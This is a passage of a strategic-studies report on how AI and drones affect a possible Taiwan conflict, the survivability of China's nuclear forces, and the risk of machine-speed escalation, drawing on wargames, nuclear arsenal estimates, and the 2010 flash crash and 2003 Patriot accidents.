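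The result holds only if the guns never run out of ammunition and can stop everything on their approach. If the attacker can overwhelm one gun by sending all ten groups the same way, the defence can never close every gap. Interceptors that cost more than the drones and take years to replace have the same weakness. In the Iran war, the United States and its partners seem to have been in the early phase, when each increase still favours the attacker. Cheap interceptor drones, rapid-fire guns or lasers could eventually move them into the later phase. That possibility is a better reason for the Pentagon's large request for counter-drone defences than the size of China's drone fleet.

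Garfinkel and Dafoe did not claim that every technology follows this pattern, and nobody knows where the turning point for drone swarms is. It may also come at a different time for a small airbase than for a whole coastline.

### Hellscape

In a war over Taiwan, the side defending the island would attack with drones. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who heads the American command for the Pacific, told the Washington Post in June 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape". Thousands of aerial drones, uncrewed boats and submersibles would attack a Chinese invasion fleet as it set out. Paparo wanted them to make the crossing miserable for a month, so that American ships and aircraft had time to arrive.

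As a rough calculation with invented numbers, suppose China sends 200 transports and each takes five drone hits to stop, since a LUCAS has only a 40-pound warhead. The defenders then need 1,000 hits. If one drone in ten gets through and hits a ship, they must launch 10,000 drones, which would cost $350 million at the price of a LUCAS. If better guidance doubles the hit rate, they need only 5,000. If Chinese guns and jammers cut the hit rate to one in fifty, they need 50,000, at $1.75 billion. Even that is about a tenth of what the Pentagon requested to buy uncrewed systems in 2027, so money for the drones is not the main obstacle.

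Distance is a bigger problem. The Taiwan Strait is about 80 miles wide at its narrowest. The first-person-view drones used in Ukraine fly about 20 miles, according to CSIS, so the United States could use them only from Taiwan or from ships and aircraft already dangerously close. The American bases on Okinawa are about 400 miles from Taipei, near the limit of a LUCAS drone's range, and Guam, around 1,700 miles away, is well beyond it.

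A long flight also gives the target time to move. A drone with the Shahed's speed of about 115 miles an hour needs three and a half hours to fly 400 miles, and a ship moving at 15 knots travels some 60 miles in that time. Someone has to update the drone's target on the way, over links that China would try to jam, or the drone has to find the ship itself, which is where onboard AI would be most valuable. The AI would also have to tell a ferry full of armoured vehicles from one full of passengers, in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes.

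The United States could store drones on Taiwan before a war, but China would object strongly and aim missiles at the depots. Some drones could reach Taiwan from Japan's southwestern islands or the northern Philippines, if those governments allowed it. Submarines and bombers could bring others, though a submarine carrying drones has less room for torpedoes. *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended more drones with longer range for this reason.

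These problems would be smaller for China. It can launch from its own coast and bring replacements there by road and rail, while supplies for Taiwan would have to come by sea or air under attack. Ukraine's partners, by contrast, can send weapons overland from Poland. *The U.S.-China Military Scorecard*, a 2015 report by the think tank RAND, concluded that geography would probably neutralise many American strengths.

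China's lead in drone production would be of limited use at the start of an invasion of Taiwan, because most of the drones its civilian factories make can't cross the strait. They would matter mainly after troops had landed. But long-range drones like the Shahed are simple, and China could probably build very large numbers of them if it chose to, which would be a serious advantage in a war that lasted six months.

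### What the wargames found

The best-known published wargame on Taiwan is *The First Battle of the Next War*, which Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham wrote for CSIS in 2023. Players simulated a Chinese invasion in 2026, running the game 24 times with different assumptions. In most games the United States, Taiwan and Japan stopped the invasion, but they lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and thousands of people. American losses usually included two aircraft carriers.

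That result required Taiwan to fight hard, the United States to join at once, and Japan to let American forces operate from bases on its territory. When Taiwan fought alone, China won. The defenders also needed plenty of long-range anti-ship missiles that aircraft could fire from beyond the reach of Chinese defences, and the United States typically ran out of its best ones in about a week.

Cheap drones are appealing partly because they could keep fighting after those missiles ran out. But the game tested the forces each side was likely to have in 2026, not a working Hellscape, so it can't show whether drones would have changed the outcome. It does show that the Iran war hurts air base defense most. Missiles destroyed most of the lost aircraft on the ground, and the Patriots and THAADs that would protect those bases are now scarce. In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*,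 Park expects low stocks to force American commanders to take more risks in deciding what to intercept.

In 2024 the Mitchell Institute, a research group tied to an association that supports the Air Force, published the results of a war game about uncrewed fighters. Its teams sent the uncrewed jets ahead as decoys, jammers and missile carriers to disrupt Chinese air defences before crewed aircraft arrived. This is a sensible way to use them, but the game started from the assumption that the jets were available and worked, which the real programme has yet to prove.

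Wargames are better for finding out which assumptions matter than for predicting who would win. The designers decide how often a missile hits and whether jamming works, and nobody has real data on either for AI weapons used against a Chinese fleet. CSIS's later game, *Lights Out?* (2025), simulated a blockade instead of an invasion. Drones waiting for a landing fleet would help much less against a blockade, because China could keep its ships farther away and cut off Taiwan's fuel.

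### Whether such weapons would deter an invasion or encourage one

Cheap drones could help deter China from invading Taiwan. An invasion fleet must cross the strait in slow ships, and only a few beaches suit a large landing, so the defenders know roughly where to look. If thousands of drones are spread over many hiding places, China can't destroy them all in an opening missile attack. If enough of the surviving drones can hit transports, China's leaders should expect heavy losses before the first troops land, which should make them less willing to invade.

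Ukraine provides good evidence for part of this argument. With hardly any navy, it used explosive uncrewed boats to sink several Russian warships, and Russia moved most of its Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea. However, people steered most of those boats by satellite link, and the Russian ships were often alone or poorly guarded. A Chinese fleet would have aircraft overhead and escorts trying to cut such links. The argument is weakest on the supply of drones. Replicator delivered only hundreds by its deadline, and a threat does little to deter an opponent who can see that it is not yet in place.

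AI weapons could instead make an invasion look easier. China could first send waves of drones to use up Taiwan's interceptors, with few Chinese casualties. Software could then find the island's command posts and missile launchers faster than the defenders could move them. If Beijing thought this would make Taiwan surrender before the United States arrived, it would be more tempted to attack.

The war in Iran is strong evidence against the hope that AI weapons can bring a quick victory. The world's most experienced air force struck 13,000 targets and killed the head of state on the first day, but still did not get a surrender. Taiwan is smaller and easier to isolate, but drones can't hold a city, and the ships carrying the troops would be as vulnerable as ever. The danger is that leaders will expect a quick victory anyway, as Feldstein thinks American leaders did. Chinese officers have no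 recent combat experience to test that belief against, and they could find an exercise in which the software wins very persuasive.

Timing may be a more immediate risk than the weapons themselves. American interceptor stocks will not recover until about 2029 or 2030, and a large drone force for the strait will also take years to build. A Chinese leader who expected the defenders to be much stronger by then would have a reason to act sooner. The shortage alone does not make an invasion attractive, because China would still have to move its army across the strait under officers who have never done anything like it. In *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, Park thinks the difference in combat experience may be enough to preserve deterrence until the stocks recover. That is plausible, but it depends on Beijing judging its own forces accurately after years of scripted exercises.

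## Whether AI could put nuclear retaliation at risk

The United States and China each avoid attacking the other's nuclear forces because they expect retaliation. If AI could find the missiles and submarines needed to retaliate, a first strike would look more promising to the attacker and more frightening to the victim. China has more to fear from this than the United States because its force is much smaller and parts of it are easier to monitor.

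### The two arsenals

*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* estimates that the United States has about 3,700 usable warheads (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* puts China's stockpile at about 620 warheads (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Kristensen, Korda and their colleagues work for the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that estimates nuclear arsenals from official documents and satellite pictures.

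| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Usable warheads | About 3,700 | About 620 |
| On missiles or at air bases | About 1,770 | Perhaps 34 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles (ICBMs) | 400, all in silos | About 475 launchers, of which over 300 may have missiles |
| Missile submarines | 14, with about 970 warheads on their missiles | 6, with 12 missile tubes each |
| Bombers | 300 warheads at American bases and 100 bombs in Europe | About 20 aircraft with up to 20 missiles |

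The figure of 34 comes from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) and is uncertain. China stores nearly all its warheads separately from the missiles that would carry them. Roughly a hundred of its ICBM launchers are large trucks that can leave their bases and hide, and the rest are silos.

China's submarines are a weak reserve. Their newest missile, the JL-3, has a range of about 10,000 km, so it cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea. From China's northern waters, it could reach only the northwestern states.

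Losing 90% of its warheads to an attack would leave the United States with about 177 of those it has deployed, and China with about 40 of the roughly 400 its ICBMs can deliver. American missile defences would have a chance to stop some of those 40. China could not carry out such an attack on the United States. Aiming two warheads at each of 400 American silos would take 800, more than China has, and it would also have to find the American submarines.

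### China's build-up

In 2019 China had about 290 warheads. Since 2020 it has built about 320 silos in three desert fields, and it is adding 30 more in the mountains for an older type of missile. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

American forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal have a poor record. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was still in the low 200s. The Pentagon has also stopped repeating a projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035, and it reported slower growth in 2024. China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, but a much larger arsenal would require producing more.

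Drawing on Chinese-language sources, Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China is expanding its nuclear force mainly because it fears the force might not survive an attack. China built its earlier missiles mainly to deter the Soviet Union. After 2011, its leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary and worried that American missile defences and counterforce weapons, which target an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities, could prevent China from retaliating.

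Other motives probably matter too. Kristensen and colleagues list national prestige and improvements in Russian and Indian forces. The Pentagon also reports that China is working on lower-yield warheads, which FDD's *China's Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025) describes as likely intended for battlefield use. Such warheads do little to help a missile survive a first strike. Some American officials think China wants parity with the United States, but even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile.

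Anyone can buy satellite pictures of missile silos, so silos protect the force through their number rather than by hiding it. China will have 368 ICBM silos when it finishes the current work, and an attacker using two warheads on each would need 736. That is more than half of the roughly 1,370 warheads on American ballistic missiles. The United States could load several hundred more from storage now that New START, its treaty with Russia limiting deployed warheads, has expired.

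An attacker may also waste warheads on empty silos, because it can be hard to tell whether a silo holds a missile even when its location is known. The Pentagon says China has loaded more than 100 silos. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies, though spy satellites may show more.

### How better searching could lead to war

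AI matters more for the launchers and submarines that do hide. The argument that it could make nuclear war or an arms race more likely goes like this:

1. A country can retaliate only with weapons that survive an attack, and mobile launchers and submarines survive by hiding.
2. AI makes them findable.
3. The rival can destroy what it finds, or the owner fears that it can.
4. Both sides therefore come under pressure to strike early in a crisis or to build more weapons.

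Some nuclear weapons, such as missiles in silos, do not rely on hiding to survive. Whether AI could put retaliation at risk also depends on how well it can find weapons, how reliably an attacker can destroy them, and what each government believes about both.

### Finding a launcher on the move

A launcher that drives at speed *v* for a time *t* after a satellite last detected it could be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)². At 40 km/h, the circle covers 1.4 square kilometres after one minute and about 140 after ten. Launchers mostly keep to roads, so the real search area is smaller, but it also grows quickly.

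A mobile launcher can also move before a weapon reaches it. An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly from the United States to China, and by then the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. If a nuclear warhead wrecks any launcher within 3 km, an area of about 28 square kilometres, covering the whole circle to destroy one launcher would take at least 45 warheads.

Faster software alone is of limited help to an attacker. If AI cuts the time between taking a picture and firing from ten minutes to one, the total delay falls from 40 minutes to 31. The search area shrinks from about 2,230 square kilometres to 1,340, which would still take at least 48 warheads to cover. An attacker needs to keep the launcher in view until the last minute and use a weapon that can change course. The warheads on American Minuteman and Trident missiles can't change course because they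 coast along a fixed path once the missile releases them.

A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. A drone already overhead might need only a minute or two, but it would have to survive deep inside Chinese airspace. A launcher that stays parked may be the easiest target, because a half-hour-old image still shows where it is. Moving the launcher reduces the risk of a strike based on an old image but makes the launcher easier for some radars to detect.

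Better sensors are removing some of the obstacles to tracking missile launchers. Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud, which ordinary cameras cannot. A satellite in low orbit sees any one place for only a few minutes at a time, so continuous coverage takes a very large number of them. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, has launched more than 200 since 2023. A satellite in a much higher orbit can watch a region for hours, but in less detail. China's Ludi Tance-4 radar satellite, launched in 2023, can make out objects about 20 metres across, roughly the length of a large missile launcher.

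Image recognition can flag possible launchers in satellite images and tell another satellite where to look. Software can also learn which garages a missile brigade uses, which fuel trucks travel with it and which roads can bear its launchers' weight.

The main difficulty in using AI to find mobile launchers is false alarms. If a region has 100 launchers among 100,000 large vehicles, and software correctly labels 99% of the launchers and 99% of the other vehicles, it finds 99 launchers but also flags 999 other vehicles. Only about 9% of its alarms are real. Checking each alarm with a second sensor would help a lot if the two sensors made different mistakes. But 99% accuracy is a generous assumption, given how poorly Maven once performed at recognising tanks in snow.

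China can make its launchers harder to find with inflatable decoys, real trucks that imitate launchers, radar-scattering nets and jammers. It can also keep launchers in underground facilities. CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* cites a Pentagon estimate that China has thousands of these facilities. Kristensen and colleagues think that tunnels across large mountain areas make it impossible to stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles.

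Tunnels may not fully protect China's ability to retaliate. An attacker could trap a launcher for days by blocking the tunnel entrances. The United States is also working on nuclear weapons for hard and deeply buried targets, including a prototype for F-15E and B-2 aircraft that it plans to complete in 2029. And because China stores its warheads separately from its missiles, an attack without warning might catch many missiles unarmed. Most analysts, however, expect any nuclear attack to follow a crisis, which would give China time to arm them.

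Past hunts for mobile missiles have gone poorly. In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led aircraft flew well over a thousand strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles and related sites. The survey that the US Air Force commissioned afterwards found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. American and Israeli forces seem to have done much better against Iran in 2026, when Iranian missile launches fell by 90% in a week. But those forces had aircraft overhead, and Iran still kept thousands of missiles and drones. Cutting launches by 90% is a great success in a conventional war, but the remaining 10% could be catastrophic if the missiles carried nuclear warheads.

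### Finding submarines

Sound travels much farther through seawater than light or radio waves, so navies mostly search for submarines by listening. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, but the pulse also reveals the searcher.

Sensors can detect louder submarines from farther away. Kristensen and colleagues cite one estimate that China's first Type 094 submarines were about a hundred times louder than the quietest American and Russian ones. If sound spread evenly in all directions, its intensity would fall with the square of the distance, so a sensor could detect the louder submarine from ten times as far away, across an area a hundred times larger. Later Type 094s are probably quieter.

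AI can help find submarines by picking out the rhythm of a propeller from the noise of merchant shipping, combining traces too faint for any one operator to report, and calculating where a drone should drop the next listening buoy. The PLA has asked companies for software that recognises submarines from sonar, so both countries are likely to get better at this.

Software can't recover a sound that never reaches the sensor. Layers of water at different temperatures bend sound and leave large areas where a sensor can't detect a submarine. A slow modern submarine may be barely louder than the sea around it. Averaging over a long period can bring out a faint, steady tone, but only if the submarine's speed and the water conditions stay the same during that period.

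Other kinds of sensor have short ranges. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector ten times as sensitive reaches only about 2.2 times as far. In 2025 Chinese researchers reported testing a quantum magnetometer that hangs beneath a drone. Such a device could be very useful for confirming a submarine's suspected position, but its range would be too short for searching an ocean.

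Also in 2025, engineers led by Meng Hao at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute published a simulation in which AI-coordinated sensors left a submarine about a 5% chance of escape. The result depends on the engineers' assumptions about how noisy the submarine is and how well the sensors work, so it is weak evidence of what would happen in a real ocean, though it suggests what Chinese engineers hope to build.

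The size of the ocean protects American submarines in particular. If they patrol 10 million square kilometres and an underwater drone can hear them from 5 km away, covering all of it at once would take about 127,000 drones. China would do better to follow each submarine from its base in Washington State or Georgia. That would require submarines or drones quiet enough to stay close to the American coast undetected.

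China's submarines are in more danger, mainly for reasons other than AI. In a war, China would probably keep them in a guarded area of the South China Sea or the Bohai Sea, where surface ships and aircraft could drive off forces hunting them. Both areas are far smaller than the Pacific, so an attacker would have less water to search. On 8 March 2026, satellite pictures showed all six submarines in port or at a shipyard, where an attacker could have found them without searching the sea.

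### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

If an attacker targets 100 mobile launchers and has an independent chance *q* of destroying each one, an average of 100 × (1 − *q*) will survive, and the chance that none survives is *q*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
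| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, the attacker is more likely than not to face retaliation. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each one.

Sending more warheads helps only against launchers the attacker has found. If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying a located launcher and failures are independent, two warheads destroy it 99% of the time. But if the attacker finds only 95% of the launchers, the chance of destroying any given launcher drops to about 94%, and six out of 100 survive on average. Much of the debate is therefore about the sensors and software used to find launchers.

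Real failures are often not independent. Suppose the attacker's software works perfectly 90% of the time, and the other 10% of the time a new kind of camouflage hides every launcher from it. On average ten launchers still survive, as in the first row of the table. But the chance that none survives is now 90% instead of 0.003%, and the chance that all 100 survive is 10%.

Shared errors can therefore make a disarming strike look either much more feasible or much more dangerous. An attacker might destroy every launcher if it has broken the code they use to report their positions, or none if it has mistaken decoys for launchers throughout. It can't find out which by testing, because only a war would test the strike realistically. Peacetime exercises can show whether the software recognises a launcher on an ordinary day, but not what the brigade would do after an order to disperse.

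### How many survivors are enough

Chinese leaders traditionally thought a few nuclear weapons would be enough. Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany. Zhang finds that in the 1980s China considered its nuclear force sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities.

This is close to minimum deterrence, which *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* describes as threatening the least damage needed to prevent an attack, with as few weapons as possible. Limited deterrence requires a much larger force, with enough weapons to inflict costly damage at every stage of a nuclear war so that the enemy can't win at any of them.

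American planners once had a more demanding standard. In the 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to be able to destroy roughly a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry after a first strike. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, thought far less destruction was enough to deter an attack. He argued in 1969 that any leader would regard a decision that cost his country even one city as a catastrophic mistake.

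Bundy was probably right about a leader deciding in peacetime, but less clearly right about one who is convinced that the other side is about to launch. Such a leader might strike first if doing so would reduce the number of incoming warheads from several hundred to ten. In Schelling's model, anything that cuts the attacker's losses lowers the threshold for striking, so even an imperfect strike can be tempting.

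### Golden Dome

Missile defence could intercept some of the missiles that survive a first strike. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which have hit their targets in a little more than half of tests. It designed them to stop a small attack from a country like North Korea.

Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping a warhead, and the defence fires four at each warhead. If ten Chinese warheads arrive, it uses 40 interceptors and has about a 52% chance of stopping them all. If 40 arrive, it has only about one interceptor for each, and around 19 get through. This calculation is optimistic about the defence because it ignores decoys and assumes that interceptors fail independently. Still, it shows why Beijing cares about a system that could do little against its whole arsenal, because the defence would be most useful against retaliation that a first strike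 had already weakened.

Golden Dome, which President Trump announced in 2025, would be far more ambitious. The plan combines satellites that track missiles with interceptors on the ground and in orbit, and the threats it is meant to counter include attacks by China and Russia. The system would depend heavily on automation. An ICBM's engines burn for only three to five minutes, and to hit it in that time, an orbiting interceptor has to start within seconds of detection. Software would have to detect the launch, predict the missile's path and choose an interceptor, perhaps for dozens of missiles at once. Later in the flight, it would have to distinguish warheads from decoys.

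AI could make those decisions faster and perhaps better, but it can't keep an orbiting interceptor above China. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so at any moment nearly all of them are over other parts of the world. The American Physical Society, an association of physicists, estimated in a 2025 study that stopping a rapid salvo of ten solid-fuelled North Korean ICBMs during their boost phase would take about 16,000 orbiting interceptors, and China could launch many more than ten missiles.

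Money is another problem. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee cut the $17 billion Golden Dome request for 2027 in its draft bill. The committee said that relying on reconciliation threatened the programme's success, and it put $9.4 billion in the regular budget for items that the administration had hoped to fund that way. If the draft contains no other money for Golden Dome, the cut is about 45%.

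DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Golden Dome is continuing on reconciliation money from 2026. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* reports that the White House has also asked Congress for permission to spend $5 billion more while temporary funding lasts. But a cut in one year's budget is unlikely to reassure Beijing much, since the silos it builds now will have to work against whatever the United States has in the 2040s.

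### The dispute over counterforce

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case that nuclear retaliation could be at risk in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). They argued that nuclear forces had become easier to destroy because missiles were more accurate and remote sensing made it harder for mobile launchers and submarines to hide. By their estimate, an American ICBM warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo rose from 54% in 1985 to 74% in 2017, and a submarine-launched missile's chance rose from 9% to 80%.

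The evidence on missile accuracy is strong because engineers can test missiles against fixed points. Sensing is harder to judge from outside, and secrecy may hide successes as well as failures. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that the United States tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles during the Cold War much better than the public knew. A lack of public evidence that launchers are vulnerable today therefore doesn't show that they are safe.

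In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), a *Foreign Affairs* article responding to newer claims about AI, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubted that AI would give any country a reliable disarming strike. The attacker would have to find nearly all of the defender's nuclear weapons at once, the defender would adapt, and no leader could be sure that the system would work the first time. The arithmetic supports their view, since raising a strike's effectiveness from 90% to 99% would be an extraordinary technical achievement, but the attacker would still be likely to lose a city.

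Edward Geist of RAND argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could help the side hiding its nuclear forces more than the side searching for them. A defender can use it to design decoys, imitate radio traffic and learn which patterns fool a rival's software. The searcher's model learns from past data, so an opponent who knows roughly how it works can hold back a new deception until the day of the attack.

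Geist's argument is persuasive for a country with a large budget and time to prepare, such as China. It would be less reassuring for a country like North Korea, which has fewer launchers, fewer roads and less territory. The argument also assumes that the defender uses its methods of deception. The PLA often scripts its exercises and has had faulty silo lids, so its camouflage may work less well in practice than it could.

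A disarming American strike on China looks very unlikely to succeed with present technology. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more convincing on whether an attacker could be certain of success. But Lieber and Press are right that an attacker could now destroy a much larger share of a small arsenal than in the 1980s, which matters to any leader who already believes nuclear war is coming.

### Actual and feared vulnerability

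Chinese planners do not know the numbers in these calculations. They know their own launchers' routines but not how well American satellites and software track the launchers, and the Pentagon has good reasons not to tell them. According to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2021), each improvement in American missile defence or precision weapons reminds Chinese experts that their deterrent might be vulnerable. That worry is decades old, and AI has added to it.

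Cautious planners assume the worst. Suppose the United States could destroy 80 of China's 100 mobile launchers, but planners in Beijing feared it could destroy 98. They would plan for two surviving launchers instead of 20. In a crisis, they would have a strong reason to take warheads out of storage early and send the launchers out of their garages. American satellites would probably see some of this, and officials in Washington would have to decide whether China was protecting its missiles or preparing to fire them.

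Overconfidence in Washington could be just as harmful, for example if a president believed that a new system tracked 98% of the launchers when it tracked only 80%.

A conventional war would make these fears worse. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead and can reach the American bases on Guam. China has about 300 launchers for it and perhaps 100 nuclear warheads. American commanders would want to find and destroy those launchers to protect their airfields, using the same satellites and software that a nuclear first strike would need. Chinese officers could not easily tell whether the Americans were defending Guam or trying to destroy China's nuclear force. Chinese officials have privately said in the past that they reserve the right to use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack hits their nuclear forces, despite China's pledge not to use them first.

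Governments may also act on fears about future AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the risks of a race to build AI that matches people at every mental task. If a country expects such a system to give its rival complete military superiority, it has a reason to attack before the rival finishes building the system. Evidence that mobile launchers are safe today would do little to reduce that fear.

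Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger arsenal could make China's leaders less anxious about the arsenal's survival and so less likely to overreact. In Schelling's example, two sides were similarly safer in a crisis with 400 missiles each than with 150. China's silos could have that effect even if some stay empty, as long as the United States can't tell which.

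## Whether machine-speed fighting makes escalation more likely

AI could turn a minor clash into a war in at least three ways. Autonomous forces could react to each other before people can intervene. One government could destroy another's uncrewed craft, thinking the act harmless, while the other treats it as a serious attack. Leaders could take advice from AI systems that tend to recommend force. Accidents with older automated weapons make the first danger believable, though no war has started that way. Governments have mostly responded mildly to losing drones. Many experiments have studied AI advice, but they are hard to interpret because the results change so much with the rules and the wording.

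### The flash-war argument

The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer made a well-known version of the argument that machine-speed fighting makes escalation more likely in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They imagined two swarms of autonomous weapons monitoring each other at close range in a severe crisis. The side that fires second may lose most of its swarm, so each side has a reason to let its software fire at the first sign of attack. If the software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a missile launch, it could then start a battle that neither government ordered.

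For autonomous weapons to cause accidental escalation, both sides must have them operating near each other and must have allowed them to fire without human approval. The software must sometimes mistake something harmless for an attack, and nobody seriously disputes that it would. One side's mistake must then set off the other side's weapons, and the exchange must do so much damage before anyone can stop it that leaders feel they have to keep fighting. Militaries can't easily check how the two sides' weapons would interact, because each keeps its software secret and can test it only against a guess at the other's.

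In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 rewrite of Directive 3000.09, argued that a government that expects to lose a very fast war in its opening hours has a reason to strike first. Schelling described a similar fear of surprise attack, but a faster war would leave less time to think. Kempkey and colleagues argue that having hours to make decisions helped the Cold War rivals keep their proxy wars from spreading. Qi worries that a high-speed battlefield might move too fast for human commanders or "seduce" them into escalating.

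### What stopped the 2010 stock-market crash

The phrase "flash war" comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when an investment firm used an automated program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on the level of share prices. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. According to the American market regulators' report, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

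Software at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Most shares were back near their earlier levels within about half an hour. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, and regulators later added automatic trading pauses, called circuit breakers, for individual shares.

The crash is good evidence that programs following sensible rules can together produce a result nobody wanted. But a stock exchange can halt all its traders at once, whereas no equivalent body can halt two navies, and a sinking can't be reversed. A navy could program its boats to stop firing and withdraw after one exchange of fire, but it would lose them if the other side's boats kept shooting, so each side would want to know that the other had the same rule.

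The analogy also overstates how easily a flash war could happen. Trading programs can pass contracts back and forth endlessly at almost no cost, but a boat with four missiles can fire only four times. A battle between small uncrewed boats would soon end for lack of missiles unless it drew in larger forces.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq showed how people supervise a fast automated weapon in practice. On 23 March, a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software, which followed programmed rules and did not use machine learning, had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the rules for recognising such missiles were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. It also found that the Patriot crew had been trained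 to trust the system and had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt. Of the Patriot accidents, this one most resembles a flash war because an automated system provoked an attack, although a person decided to fire.

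On 2 April a Patriot battery killed an American Navy pilot, Nathan White. Crews had been keeping their launchers on standby because of the earlier Tornado shootdown. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that when a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic-fire mode and launched two missiles.

A Pentagon advisory panel noted in 2005 that friendly aircraft sorties had outnumbered Iraqi ballistic missiles by about 4,000 to one, so even a low error rate was likely to produce false alarms. The friendly-fire accidents are strong evidence that a person with a veto may not use it in time, and that new orders after one accident may not prevent the next. They are weaker evidence about escalation, because the victims were allies with good reason to believe the accidents were mistakes. China would have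 less reason to believe that if its own forces were hit.

### An encounter near Taiwan

In a hypothetical crisis, several American and Chinese uncrewed boats armed with small missiles are patrolling east of Taiwan, with crewed warships 30 nautical miles behind them.

| Time | What happens | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The day before | Both commanders allow their boats to return fire without asking | Either commander, by requiring approval for each shot or keeping the boats farther apart |
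| 4 minutes before the first shot | Two boats five nautical miles apart head towards each other, each at 30 knots | Operators on either side, by turning a boat away, unless jamming has cut the link |
| 10 seconds before | The Chinese boat launches a small scouting drone, and American software labels it a missile | An operator who happens to be watching that boat |
| First shot | The American boat fires from one mile away, and its missile arrives in about six seconds | Probably nobody |
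| The next 30 seconds | Other boats on both sides return fire | Nobody, unless a commander had limited the number of shots in advance |
| The next 10 minutes | Crewed warships learn of the battle and see more boats approaching | The ships' captains, unless their own defences are on automatic |
| The next few hours | Both governments hear conflicting accounts | National leaders, by accepting the loss or asking the other side what happened |

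People lose control for less than a minute, but the outcome depends heavily on decisions they made the day before. An operator watching one boat might notice that the supposed missile is a scouting drone, but an operator watching twenty probably would not. The exchange itself destroys some uncrewed boats and kills no one. It becomes a war only if a captain or a leader decides to continue, or if automatic defences spread the fighting to crewed ships.

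Those later decisions may not be calm. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, responded to a similar accident. The teams advised the American president as an aircraft carrier and its escorts faced many small boats from China's maritime militia near the Taiwan Strait. In the second half of the game, a new AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. About 65% of the teams that had begun with de-escalatory steps then chose actions the researchers classed as aggressive, compared with 94% of the teams that had begun aggressively.

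The misfire may not have caused the shift, because every version of the game included it. The teams' second-round choices did change depending on whether China was trying to escalate or to preserve the status quo. Telling teams that the weapon was accurate or that its crew was well trained made no measurable difference to their instructions for using it.

### Responses to the loss of drones

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues, describes a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia with autonomous systems on both sides. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Replacing crewed ships with uncrewed ones puts fewer people at risk, but it can make the meaning of an attack less clear. The researchers also concluded that uncrewed forces may deter less than crewed ones, because an attacker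 who destroys them kills nobody, and that allies might see a switch to machines as a sign of weaker American commitment. The game was exploratory and had no matching version with only crewed forces, so it identifies these risks without measuring them.

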